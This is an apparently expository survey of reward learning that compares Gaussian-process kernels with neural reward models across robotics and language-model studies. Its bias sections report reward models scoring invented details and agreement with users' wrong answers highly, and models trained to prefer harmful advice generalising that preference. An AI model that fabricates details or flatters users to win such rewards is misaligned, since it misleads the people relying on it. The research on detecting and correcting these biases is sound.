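| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the nine blocks most similar to the original has the same reward, and five have the opposite reward. Suppose we train a Gaussian process on the exact rewards of all nine, using an RBF kernel with a length scale of 1 and coding red as 0 and blue as 1. It predicts a reward of −0.77 for the original block, whose true reward is +1. The posterior standard deviation is 0.40, so the true reward is more than four standard deviations from the prediction.

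The RBF kernel fails because the reward depends heavily on whether the number of blue cells is even or odd. That alone accounts for 49% of the variance in reward over all 512 possible blocks, while the best linear function of the nine colors accounts for 5.5%. Changing any one cell switches the number between even and odd, but the kernel treats blocks that differ in one cell as having nearly the same reward. It assigns less than a millionth of its prior variance to the even-or-odd pattern.

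Jin and colleagues found that GPIRL did reasonably well on the grid that the demonstrations came from, but the deep Gaussian process did significantly better on a new grid. Blocks with different rewards were mixed in the original feature space but formed separate clusters in the space the deep Gaussian process learned.

The best method in this comparison was a kernel method, so the result doesn't show that networks beat kernels. Binaryworld comes from a 2015 paper by Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner on deep networks for inverse reinforcement learning, but Jin and colleagues did not test a deep network, arguing that most deep models need too much data for the task. A designer who knew that the number of blue cells mattered could also have made it the only feature, which would have left the kernel just ten values to learn.

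### Is the learned similarity human?

A network that learns its own features may learn some that people wouldn't use, but others match human categories. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models to favor plausible but harmful advice over sound advice, using 1,000 pairs of responses. The responses in each pair were similar in length and hedging, so style didn't distinguish them. The trained models also favored harmful answers to general questions outside the training data, but a benign control did not. People would group such answers together too. A kernel that measured only shared topics would not extend the preference to other subjects.

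Other tests show reward models relying on differences people would ignore. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. The changes included paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, and were meant to leave the correct ranking unchanged. All ten leading models tested did worse, in many cases worse than chance. The scalar reward model with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

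In the benchmark's math questions, every correct solution put its answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the models' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The models had treated solutions as similar partly because their answers were formatted the same way.

Wu and colleagues then trained a model to give paraphrases similar scores. For each response y with human rating s, a language model wrote a paraphrase y′, and training minimised

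(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²,

with α = 10. The second term has the same effect as a Gaussian prior on the difference between the two scores, with a tenth of the variance of the rating noise. It therefore gives the network the kind of assumption that a kernel makes, that paraphrases have nearly equal rewards. The table compares its accuracy with that of a standard model.

| Category | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, changed text |
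|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made the model more robust in every category but less accurate on the original text. On safety, it was also less accurate on the changed text. Oddly, the model improved more on changes it had never trained on than on some paraphrases. The loss of accuracy from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points for difficult chat and rose from 4.9 to 5.5 for reasoning. Still, when the researchers used the two models to pick the best of 64 responses or to choose training data, a language-model judge preferred the robust model's results in up to 59% of cases.

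### Length, style and spacing

Someone has to think of the changes before running these tests. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose features that might raise a reward model's scores. Other language models then rewrote responses to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model scored the rewritten responses higher on average but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the originals.

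They applied the method to an open reward model from the company Skywork that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. In answers to political questions, putting three spaces between words raised the reward by 0.41 in one batch, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. Typos lowered the reward, so the model wasn't simply insensitive to messy text.

A more serious bias appeared when users asked about events that had never happened. Adding specific invented details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of that size means 93% of people would prefer the invented details, but the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

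Some biases depended on the question. For example, the reward model favored lists in answers to how-to questions but not in general, and people might have the same preference. Wang and colleagues found candidate biases in only 7 of their 20 topics, and 10 of the 17 candidates held up on new data. A language model both wrote the edits and judged them, so the results measure disagreement between the reward model and the language model, not between the reward model and people, though few people are likely to prefer triple spaces.

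The best-known bias is toward long responses, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that some newer reward models are biased toward short ones. It tested five reward models on math questions, using a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a correct one padded to about 480. An older model chose the correct answer over the incorrect one far more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models showed the reverse pattern and sometimes scored the short incorrect answer above the padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

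Fein and colleagues also found that beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored answers that agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right.

Some of these features come from accidents in how people collected the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a small reward model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of the same data, leaving each comparison out of five of them. They measured how much the model memorized a comparison by taking its average probability of the right answer when trained with that comparison and subtracting the average when trained without it.

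In one dataset of responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of how well the reward models did was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognise the styles of the language models whose responses people preferred more often, and predicted that people would prefer responses in those styles. This works on average, but it fails whenever one of those language models gives a bad answer. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models mostly memorised easy comparisons, where one response was much better, and not the difficult ones where memorisation might have been useful.

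### Removing a direction

The most direct repair edits the kernel. To find the direction in the embedding that represents length, Fein and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of short answers from that of long ones and scaled the result to a vector p of length 1. They then replaced each embedding h with h − (p·h)p. For the linear kernel of the reward head, this changes the similarity of two responses from h·h' to

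h·h' − (p·h)(p·h').

A difference along p now has no effect on the score. Removing p from the reward head's weights instead gives the same scores. *BiasReducer* (2026) also corrects biases by changing only those weights.

For the older model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. Average accuracy over the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to math questions, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

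Other researchers change the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tunes reward models on about 1,000 examples for each bias, covering length, structure and jargon. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for cases where the reward model disagrees with people and keeps a proposed explanation only if edits in both directions change the score as the explanation predicts. All these repairs require someone to decide which differences shouldn't matter, much as the designer of a kernel does.

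That decision is harder when a feature is only sometimes relevant. Agreeing with a user, for example, is bad only when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction for agreement as well, but couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

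## What happens when robots learn from a few dozen comparisons?

Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of comparisons, but a person teaching a robot at home may be willing to answer only a few dozen. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. In active learning, an algorithm uses the answers so far to choose the next question.

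### Choosing a question

A good question is one whose answer the model can't predict but the person finds easy. Suppose a robot asks someone to choose between two nearly identical ways of handing over a cup. The model can't predict the answer, but the person has no real preference either, so the answer is mostly noise. Information gain separates these two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function).

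H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 answer and 0 for a certain one. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's reward function were known, averaged over possible reward functions weighted by their probability under the model.

With most models, estimating the second term means sampling many reward functions. A Gaussian process makes this unnecessary, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) show in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, an extended version of their 2020 study. Let Δ be the expected difference between the two rewards, g the variance of that difference, and s² the variance of the noise in the answer. To a close approximation, the information gain is

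h(Φ(Δ/√(s² + g))) − √(c/(c + g)) exp(−Δ²/(2(c + g))),

where h(p) is the entropy of an answer with probability p, and c = (π ln 2)s²/2, or about 1.09s². (Both versions of the study print a formula in which c is half this size. It would credit some questions with a quarter of a bit even when the model already knew both rewards exactly.) The posterior supplies Δ and g directly. With s = 1, the formula gives these values in bits:

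| Expected gap Δ | Variance g | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the rewards were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

When Δ = 0, the model gives each answer a 50% probability at either variance, but the answer is nine times as informative when the model's uncertainty about the two rewards is high.

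The kernel therefore influences which questions people get. Before any answers, two behaviors with prior variance 1 and similarity r have g = 2(1 − r). The information gain from comparing them is 0.41 bits at r = 0 but only 0.009 bits at r = 0.99. If a kernel wrongly assigns a similarity near 1 to doses of two and twelve tablets, active learning will avoid the comparison that would correct the error. Random questions would occasionally include it.

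### Three simulated robots

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots. In Driver, a car responds to another car cutting in. The four features of each trajectory are speed, heading, distance to the other car and distance to the lane center. In Tosser, a robot hits a falling capsule toward some baskets. The features are how far the capsule travels and how often it flips. Swimmer, which they added in the extended version, is a robot with three links and two motors. Its ten features are averages of its angles, velocities and torques, so nobody had to design them.

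A simulated person answered up to 200 questions according to a reward that was either linear or quadratic in the features. When the reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear model on all three robots. When it was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up on Driver and Tosser. On Swimmer it was still improving after 200 questions but had not caught up.

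Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the number of features. A linear model has only ten weights to learn for Swimmer, while a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel also has to rule out many possible curves. They suggest tracking the probability that the reward is linear. Adding a linear kernel to the RBF kernel would be simpler and have a similar effect, because the model could then fit a linear trend without many local observations.

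The Gaussian process also learned much faster from questions chosen by information gain than from random ones, but this result depends on the test set. Random controls mostly produce dull trajectories, in which the car barely moves or the robot misses the capsule. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested on trajectories well spread out over the features. They note that on a test set full of dull trajectories, random questions can look as good or better.

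### Finding only the best behavior

Someone wearing a powered exoskeleton wants the most comfortable gait and doesn't care how two uncomfortable gaits compare. Tucker and colleagues used Thompson sampling for this problem in 2020. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues tested, each question asks the person to compare the winner of the previous question with the best behavior under one random draw from the posterior.

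They compared it with their own method, which in every question pairs the current best guess with another behavior chosen by information gain. They drew the true rewards from the Gaussian process prior, so the model's assumptions were correct by construction.

On Tosser, both methods did about as well as unrestricted information gain. On Swimmer, including the best guess led to the smallest loss of reward throughout the 200 questions. On Driver, including it worked better at first, but unrestricted information gain eventually did better, perhaps because it also explored behaviors that had wrongly looked bad. Thompson sampling started well on Swimmer but fell behind. Bıyık and colleagues suspect it tends to compare behaviors with nearly equal rewards, which makes the answers noisy.

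Thompson sampling, though, took less than a hundredth of a second per question. Unrestricted information gain took about 83 seconds, because the algorithm had to score every pair among 1,000 trajectories. Each pair took less than 0.2 milliseconds to score, but there were nearly 500,000 of them. At 83 seconds per question, a person answering 15 questions would spend about 20 minutes waiting. Fixing one of the two trajectories cut the time per question to 0.12 seconds.

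### The mini-golf study

The study with real people used a Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Ten people taught it a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately gave each target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know where the targets were, and it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot.

Each person answered 50 comparisons in shuffled order. Three methods were each trained on a different 15, and the remaining five, chosen at random, were used to test all three. The robot then played the best shot according to each model, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

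| Method | Accuracy on test comparisons | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear model, information gain | 0.62 | 3.4 |

Both advantages of the active Gaussian process were statistically significant (p < 0.05). The accuracies come from only 50 test answers in total, so 0.74 means 37 correct predictions and 0.62 means 31. The ratings are more convincing because they measure what the robot did.

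The linear model matched the accuracy of the Gaussian process trained on random questions, but its shots were much worse. A linear reward can't be highest at a target in the middle, because each extra unit of speed or angle changes the reward by the same amount. The shot it rates highest is always at the edge of what the robot can do, usually in a corner. If a person's favorite targets are mostly on the left, for example, a linear model can correctly predict which shot they prefer in many pairs and still choose a final shot that misses all of those targets.

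The task had two well-chosen features and a reward that no linear function of them could fit, so it suited the Gaussian process. Bıyık and colleagues argue that neural networks would have too many parameters to benefit from active learning, but didn't test one in either version of the study.

### Asking people how sure they are

A person can also give more than one bit of information per question. In *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) ask people to choose and then say whether they are very confident, confident, uncertain or very uncertain. The stated confidence sets the noise level u in the probit model for that answer.

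Peng and colleagues choose the four values of u by their effect on the fitted gap after a single answer. The gap is as large as possible for a very confident answer, two thirds of that for a confident one, one third for an uncertain one and nearly zero for a very uncertain one. The largest gap comes from a moderate noise level, so "very confident" can't mean zero noise. A noiseless answer cuts the prior in two, and the Laplace approximation uses the peak of the remaining half, which is right at the cut, where the gap is zero.

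People also differ in what they mean by "confident". To adjust for this, Peng and colleagues show each person pairs of options with known scores and ask how confident they would be about each pair.

In simulation, the method learned rewards that correlated more closely with the true reward than those learned by three earlier Gaussian process methods. For a person's preferred room temperature, the correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the best earlier method. For the importance of places on a cluttered table, it was 0.97 against 0.80, and for driving, it was 0.88 against 0.73.

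But the earlier methods used only the choices, while this one also used confidence levels computed from the true difference in reward. A choice with four levels of confidence can carry up to three bits rather than one, so the improvement mainly shows that accurate confidence reports are valuable. A real person's reports would be less accurate.

Peng and colleagues also reduce the variance near behaviors that people judged confidently. This is a rule of thumb that does not follow from Bayes' rule. It makes the robot more likely to ask about pairs that people find hard to compare, which the original form of information gain was meant to avoid.

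### How many comparisons do neural reward models need?

A neural reward model can work from a robot's raw state, such as its position and joint angles, so nobody has to pick a few features in advance. However, it usually needs many more comparisons. PEBBLE, for example, is a widely used method that trains a neural reward model and a policy together. According to *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), its standard setup on simulated arm tasks uses 50 comparisons every 5,000 training steps, or 5,000 in total. When Cao and colleagues reduced the total to about 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%.

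They found that a rough initial reward can replace many comparisons. Their model is

r(x) = r₀(x) + r′(x),

where r₀ might be the negative distance between the robot's hand and an object, and the network learns only the correction r′. In Gaussian process terms, r₀ is a prior mean. With a handwritten r₀, or one written by a language model, the success rate stayed at 85% or higher despite the reduced feedback. An r₀ learned from demonstrations worked less well when comparisons were scarce.

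Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers answer 400 questions about a robot opening a window. The model with an initial reward learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. However, the interface displayed a total reward above each clip, which may have influenced the volunteers' answers.

### Tracking uncertainty in a few directions

A neural network can also learn from a few dozen comparisons if an algorithm tracks its uncertainty well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, a method for doing this. The paper's standard network has two hidden layers of 64 units and more than 4,000 weights. A full covariance matrix for those weights would have over 16 million entries, and its size would grow with the square of the number of weights. PreferenceEKF instead tracks uncertainty along 200 directions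 in the space of weights.

It first trains the network on eight comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in which the weights moved. From then on, the weights are

w = w₀ + Az,

where w₀ is the last snapshot, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and z says how far to move along each. The model's belief about z is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ.

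After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates this belief. Engineers often use such filters to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter approximates the Bradley-Terry probability by a straight line around the current mean, then computes

new μ = old μ + K × (answer − predicted probability).

The gain K determines how far the network's weights move in each direction, and it is larger in directions where the model is more uncertain. The filter uses only the newest answer for each update, without retraining on old ones. To choose a question, the algorithm draws 100 networks from the Gaussian and uses their predictions to estimate the information gain.

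This brings the neural approach close to the kernel one. For small changes in z, the rewards of two behaviors covary by

k(x, x') = ∇r(x)ᵀ Σ ∇r(x'),

where the gradients are with respect to z. Around its current mean, PreferenceEKF is therefore approximately a Gaussian process. At the start, its kernel is proportional to the neural tangent kernel restricted to 200 directions. The early training determines which differences between behaviors the kernel can detect, and the kernel changes somewhat as the mean moves.

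### What PreferenceEKF achieved

Zhou and Biyik tested it on 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot behavior that includes simulated running, twirling a pen and navigating mazes. A simulated person compared clips of 50 steps, answering eight warm-up questions and 60 more. They compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways to measure a network's uncertainty:

- an ensemble of five networks
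- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network
- a Laplace approximation for the whole network
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, applied to the last layer only

PreferenceEKF predicted answers significantly better than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation (p < 0.001 for each). It was about as good as Markov chain Monte Carlo (p = 0.064) but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours. Its lead over the ensemble depended partly on the ensemble's size. In a smaller test with five networks per method, PreferenceEKF gave the correct answer a typical probability of 80%, compared with 60% for the ensemble. With 100 networks each, the figures were 77% and 73%.

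Active learning helped PreferenceEKF surprisingly little. Questions chosen by information gain were not significantly better than random ones (p = 0.077), although they helped the ensemble a lot. If the test clips resembled the pool of possible questions, random questions would already have trained the model well for the test. Bıyık and colleagues avoided this effect by using a spread-out test set.

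On one of the walking tasks, PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It came second to the active ensemble on the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. All these results depend on three noise settings, and Zhou and Biyik found performance sensitive to each. A robot with a new user would have no test set for tuning them.

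With crowdsourced human labels, none of the five methods predicted answers well, and none benefited from active learning. Zhou and Biyik blame disagreement between the annotators, which a single Gaussian can't represent. That is plausible, but they didn't test the method on one real person's answers, so the labels may have been hard to predict for other reasons too.

Better predictions also did not lead to better behavior. Policies trained on the five methods' rewards performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly short of policies trained on the true reward.

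### Where does a network overtake a Gaussian process?

None of these studies compares a Gaussian process with a neural network on the same task, so we can only estimate where one starts to outperform the other. The number of comparisons alone is a poor guide. PEBBLE needs thousands partly because its policy keeps changing and producing new behavior for people to judge, whereas PreferenceEKF learned from 68 comparisons of recorded behavior.

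The number of features is probably more important. Having people judge one behavior for every combination of low, medium and high feature values takes 9 behaviors with two features, 81 with four, 243 with five and 59,049 with ten. Two hundred comparisons involve at most 400 behaviors, enough to cover about five features. A Gaussian process can handle more features if only a few of them matter or if each affects the reward separately, provided its kernel reflects this.

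The Gaussian process is better supported by the evidence for up to about five well-chosen features and 200 comparisons. That evidence includes the only test here in which a model learned each person's own preferences from that person's answers alone. A network is more practical for images or raw states with dozens of numbers. For around ten features, most of the evidence comes from Swimmer, where the result depended on whether the true reward was linear. People could also help a network find a few relevant features, as in SIRL, and a Gaussian process could then learn the reward from those features.

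A direct comparison could repeat the mini-golf study with both models learning from the same answers, first with speed and angle as inputs and then with the robot's raw joint movements. Each model would also need its own actively chosen questions, since the best question for one may be poor for the other. The final shots would matter more than accuracy, because accuracy was a poor guide to how well the robot behaved in both the mini-golf study and the D4RL tests.

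## Can a kernel method be put on top of a language model?

Most neural reward models already have a simple kernel method on top, because a reward head with a Gaussian prior on its weights is a Gaussian process. Developers can also replace the head with a more flexible kernel or train the kernel and the embedding together.

### The reward head as a Gaussian process

Let z be the embedding of a response x, a list of D numbers, and let the reward be r(x) = w·z. Suppose that each weight in w has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance s². The rewards of any set of responses are then sums of the same Gaussian weights, so they have a joint Gaussian distribution, as a Gaussian process requires. Its kernel is

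k(x, x') = E[(w·z)(w·z')] = zᵀE[wwᵀ]z' = s² z·z',

the inner product of the two embeddings, multiplied by s². Developers who penalise large squared weights in the head are already using this prior, although they keep only the peak of the posterior.

The Laplace approximation supplies the uncertainty. For comparison i, let Δᵢ be the embedding of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let pᵢ be the probability that the fitted model gives to the answer. The second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights form the matrix

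H = I/s² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ.

As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain, the weights then have approximate posterior covariance H⁻¹. The standard deviation of a response's reward is therefore

√(zᵀH⁻¹z),

and for the gap between two responses, the difference of their embeddings takes the place of z.

The two formulas always agree, because a standard identity of linear algebra turns one into the other. The earlier example of two behaviors with similarity 0.5 illustrates this. With s = 1 and embeddings of length 1, Δ also has length 1. After one answer, the model gives that answer a 60% probability, so H equals 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.24 in the direction of Δ. The variance of the gap is therefore 1/1.24 ≈ 0.81, the same as before.

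The two forms differ in how much memory and computation they need. With D = 4,096, H has about 17 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes at double precision. Building it takes one pass through the comparisons, and inverting it takes on the order of D³ steps, or about 70 billion, which a modern processor can do in seconds. After that, computing the uncertainty of a new response takes about D² multiplications, regardless of the number of training comparisons. The kernel form needs less memory and computation when there are fewer comparisons than embedding dimensions. With 50 comparisons, the dueling kernel needs only a 50-by-50 matrix.

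Unlike most Gaussian processes, this one is parametric. It has D weights regardless of the amount of training data, and it can represent only rewards that are weighted sums of the D numbers.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar formula, but sums the outer products of the embeddings themselves instead of their differences. Suppose that both responses in each of 1,000 training pairs are in French, and that this sets one coordinate of every embedding to 1. The coordinate cancels in each comparison, so people's answers contain no information about its weight. With s = 1, H leaves the standard deviation of that weight at 1. The sum over embeddings reaches 2,001 in that coordinate, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.02. This understates the uncertainty when the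 model compares a French response with an English one, but has no effect when it compares two French responses.

### Using the head to choose comparisons

Shen and colleagues use H to decide which pairs people should judge. One of their rules picks the pairs that make the determinant of H as large as possible, which makes the range of plausible weights as small as possible. A single new comparison multiplies the determinant by

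1 + p(1 − p)g,

where g is the current variance of the gap between the two rewards. Like information gain, this favors pairs for which both the answer and the rewards are uncertain. In tests of eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, two rules from classical experimental design did best. Comparing responses to different prompts also made the labels more useful. The French example suggests why, since only a comparison across prompts can reveal the value of something that all responses to one prompt share.

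Choosing comparisons this way can backfire if a language model judges the comparisons in place of people. According to *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026), the judge's errors may cancel out over ordinary comparisons, but they don't when an algorithm concentrates its comparisons on certain directions in the embedding.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, tested the approach in RLHF. They applied the Laplace approximation to the head, which has about 512 weights, of a small language model, Pythia-70M. For each prompt, the policy generated several responses. The algorithm drew one set of rewards from the posterior, chose the response with the highest reward, and paired it with another that was either strong or hard to predict. Another reward model replaced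 the human annotator.

With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of the annotator's choices at the best setting and 56.1% when the pairs were chosen at random, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. All five settings beat random pairs in both tests, though even the best accuracies are low. Cercola and colleagues also trained the last two layers of the network, about 6 million weights, but measured uncertainty only in the head, so the method ignores most of what the comparisons left uncertain. By contrast, the 200 directions that Zhou and Biyik track can involve weights throughout the network.

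Cercola and colleagues also tested their method against a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel at finding the minimum of a standard test function. Their method ended with 44% less error in two dimensions. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. They attribute its slowness to computation time that grows with the cube of the number of data points. But 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 points, whose kernel matrix takes up less than 14 megabytes, so the implementation was probably at fault. Both methods also amount to Gaussian processes by the equivalence above, one with a fixed kernel on the raw inputs and the other with a linear kernel on learned features. The result is therefore stronger evidence for learned features than against Gaussian processes.

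### What does it cost to freeze the embedding?

If the embedding stays frozen, developers can compute it once, store it and train many reward models on it. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing this. They stored embeddings of 2,048 numbers from Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and trained either a small neural network or a set of decision trees on them. For comparison, they trained GPT-2 as a reward model and fine-tuned Gemma 2B with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The times below cover training on 10,000 samples and evaluating on 4,000.

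| Reward model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on stored embeddings | CPU | 8 seconds |
| Small network on stored embeddings | CPU | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2 | GPU | 15 minutes |
| Gemma 2B with LoRA | GPU | 79 minutes |

A stronger reward model provided the labels, with error rates from 5% to 45%, and the number of comparisons ranged from 500 to 10,000. The models on stored embeddings beat GPT-2 in every condition. They consistently matched the fine-tuned Gemma 2B on harmlessness but fell behind it on helpfulness, where the fine-tuned model gained more from additional and cleaner labels. With few or very noisy labels, the models on stored embeddings did as well or better.

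None of these models was a Gaussian process, but a Gaussian process on the same embeddings would have the same limit. The study also didn't include full fine-tuning of a large model, which would probably widen the gap on helpfulness. Frozen embeddings therefore look like a good choice for a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, but a poor one for a million.

### A nonlinear kernel on frozen embeddings

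A linear head can only favor extremes, like the linear model in the mini-golf study. An RBF kernel on the embeddings avoids this, but the computation again grows with the cube of the number of judged responses, and the model has to learn a function over thousands of dimensions.

Researchers tried Gaussian processes on text before RLHF became standard for language models. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, used 10 to 100 comparisons to learn a ranking of summaries, which served as the reward for reinforcement learning. They used a linear Bradley-Terry model because Gaussian processes were too slow. An improved Gaussian process method was soon fast enough, and it was better than an LSTM, a type of neural network, at ranking arguments by how convincing they were. Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, then applied it to summaries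 and to answers on question-and-answer websites. Each update took about a second on a desktop computer without a graphics card.

The inputs were embeddings of 768 numbers from BERT, an early language model. The prior mean of their Gaussian process was the score from a neural network trained on other questions, and the comparisons corrected that score for one question at a time. A simulated user, right 83% of the time, compared pairs from 100 candidate answers. The table shows how often the top-ranked answer was the accepted one after ten comparisons.

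| Method | Apple questions | Travel questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT scores alone | 40% | 62% |
| Linear model, random pairs | 17% | 32% |
| Gaussian process, random pairs | 41% | 63% |
| Gaussian process, information gain | 8% | 10% |
| Gaussian process, expected improvement | 61% | 79% |

Expected improvement compares the current best answer with the one most likely to beat it by a wide margin. Since random pairs barely changed the accuracy, nearly all the improvement came from choosing the right answers to compare. Information gain did very badly because it selected poor answers with uncertain scores. When the kernel treats two answers as unrelated, comparing them raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's but has little effect on other scores. The better of two bad answers can then score higher than a good answer that nobody has asked about.

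The summaries allow a fairer comparison between kernels. After 100 random comparisons on embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the linear model's scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.54 with the simulated user's true scores on three collections. The Gaussian process's scores correlated at 0.35 to 0.42, slightly below the 0.38 to 0.44 of the neural network it started from. The simulated user was right only 66% of the time here, and a flexible model can fit more of that noise. With expected improvement, though, the Gaussian process found better top summaries than the linear model. On two of the three collections, it found even better ones when Simpson and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 205 simple features, mostly the presence of common word pairs.

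### Training the embedding and the kernel together

Deep kernel learning passes the inputs through a neural network g and applies a standard kernel to the result:

k_deep(x, x') = k(g(x), g(x')).

It then adjusts the weights of the network and the settings of the kernel together to maximise the marginal likelihood. For numerical ratings y with any noise included in K, the log of the marginal likelihood is

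−½ log|K| − ½ yᵀK⁻¹y + constant.

The first term penalizes complex kernels, and the second rewards a good fit. Many researchers expected the penalty to prevent overfitting, but *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) found that it may not. On a toy problem with 200 points, an ordinary Gaussian process fitted a smooth curve, while the deep kernel produced a jagged one that behaved erratically outside the range of the data. The same network trained in the usual way overfitted less than the deep kernel.

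They proved that if the overall variance of the kernel is adjustable, the second term equals −N/2 at the optimum for any kernel, where N is the number of ratings. Kernels then differ only in the first term, and they argued that a flexible network can improve this term by making all the points highly correlated. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that the best variance depends on the data, so the quality of the fit still matters.

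Two noise-free ratings show what each side gets right. If both ratings are 1 and the two points have correlation r, the best variance is 1/(1 + r), and the log marginal likelihood is ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)) plus a constant, which grows without limit as r approaches 1. If the ratings are 1 and −1, the log term changes sign, so the log marginal likelihood falls without limit instead. The marginal likelihood therefore penalises correlation between points with different ratings, as Wilson and colleagues say. But a large network can get around the penalty by mapping each training point to its own rating on a line. The reward is then linear in the new space, so a very long length scale fits it perfectly and nearly all the points are highly correlated, but nothing ensures that the network will place new points correctly.

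*Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) agrees that a deep kernel can overfit while appearing simple. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can mislead, and recommend choosing a training method to suit the data. The methods they list include training the network first and then freezing it.

Putting a Gaussian process on a frozen network did well in one of the tests by Ober and colleagues, which predicted people's ages from 23,708 photographs. The network alone had an error of 0.40 standard deviations. Adding the Gaussian process reduced this to 0.31 or 0.23, depending on how many images each training step used, while further joint training gave 0.38 or 0.34. The frozen results varied a lot between runs, and the differences between methods mostly disappeared when the researchers added altered copies of the images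 to the dataset. On the toy problem, the researchers fixed the overfitting by sampling many networks instead of choosing one, but the most accurate sampling method is too slow for large datasets. These tests used ratings and class labels, not comparisons, but overfitting should be at least as great a risk with a few hundred comparisons.

### Kernels that learn their own metric

A kernel can also learn which differences matter without training a neural network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced recursive feature machines, which use the kernel

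k(x, x') = exp(−γ√((x − x')ᵀM(x − x'))).

M starts as the identity matrix, which gives every feature the same weight. The method fits a function f with this kernel, replaces M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the training points, and repeats. The gradient ∇f measures how fast the prediction changes with each feature. If f changes ten times as fast with politeness as with any other feature, M gives politeness a hundred times the weight. The distance takes a square root, so one unit of politeness counts as much as ten units of any other feature. M can also stretch combinations of features, which a separate length scale for each feature can't do.

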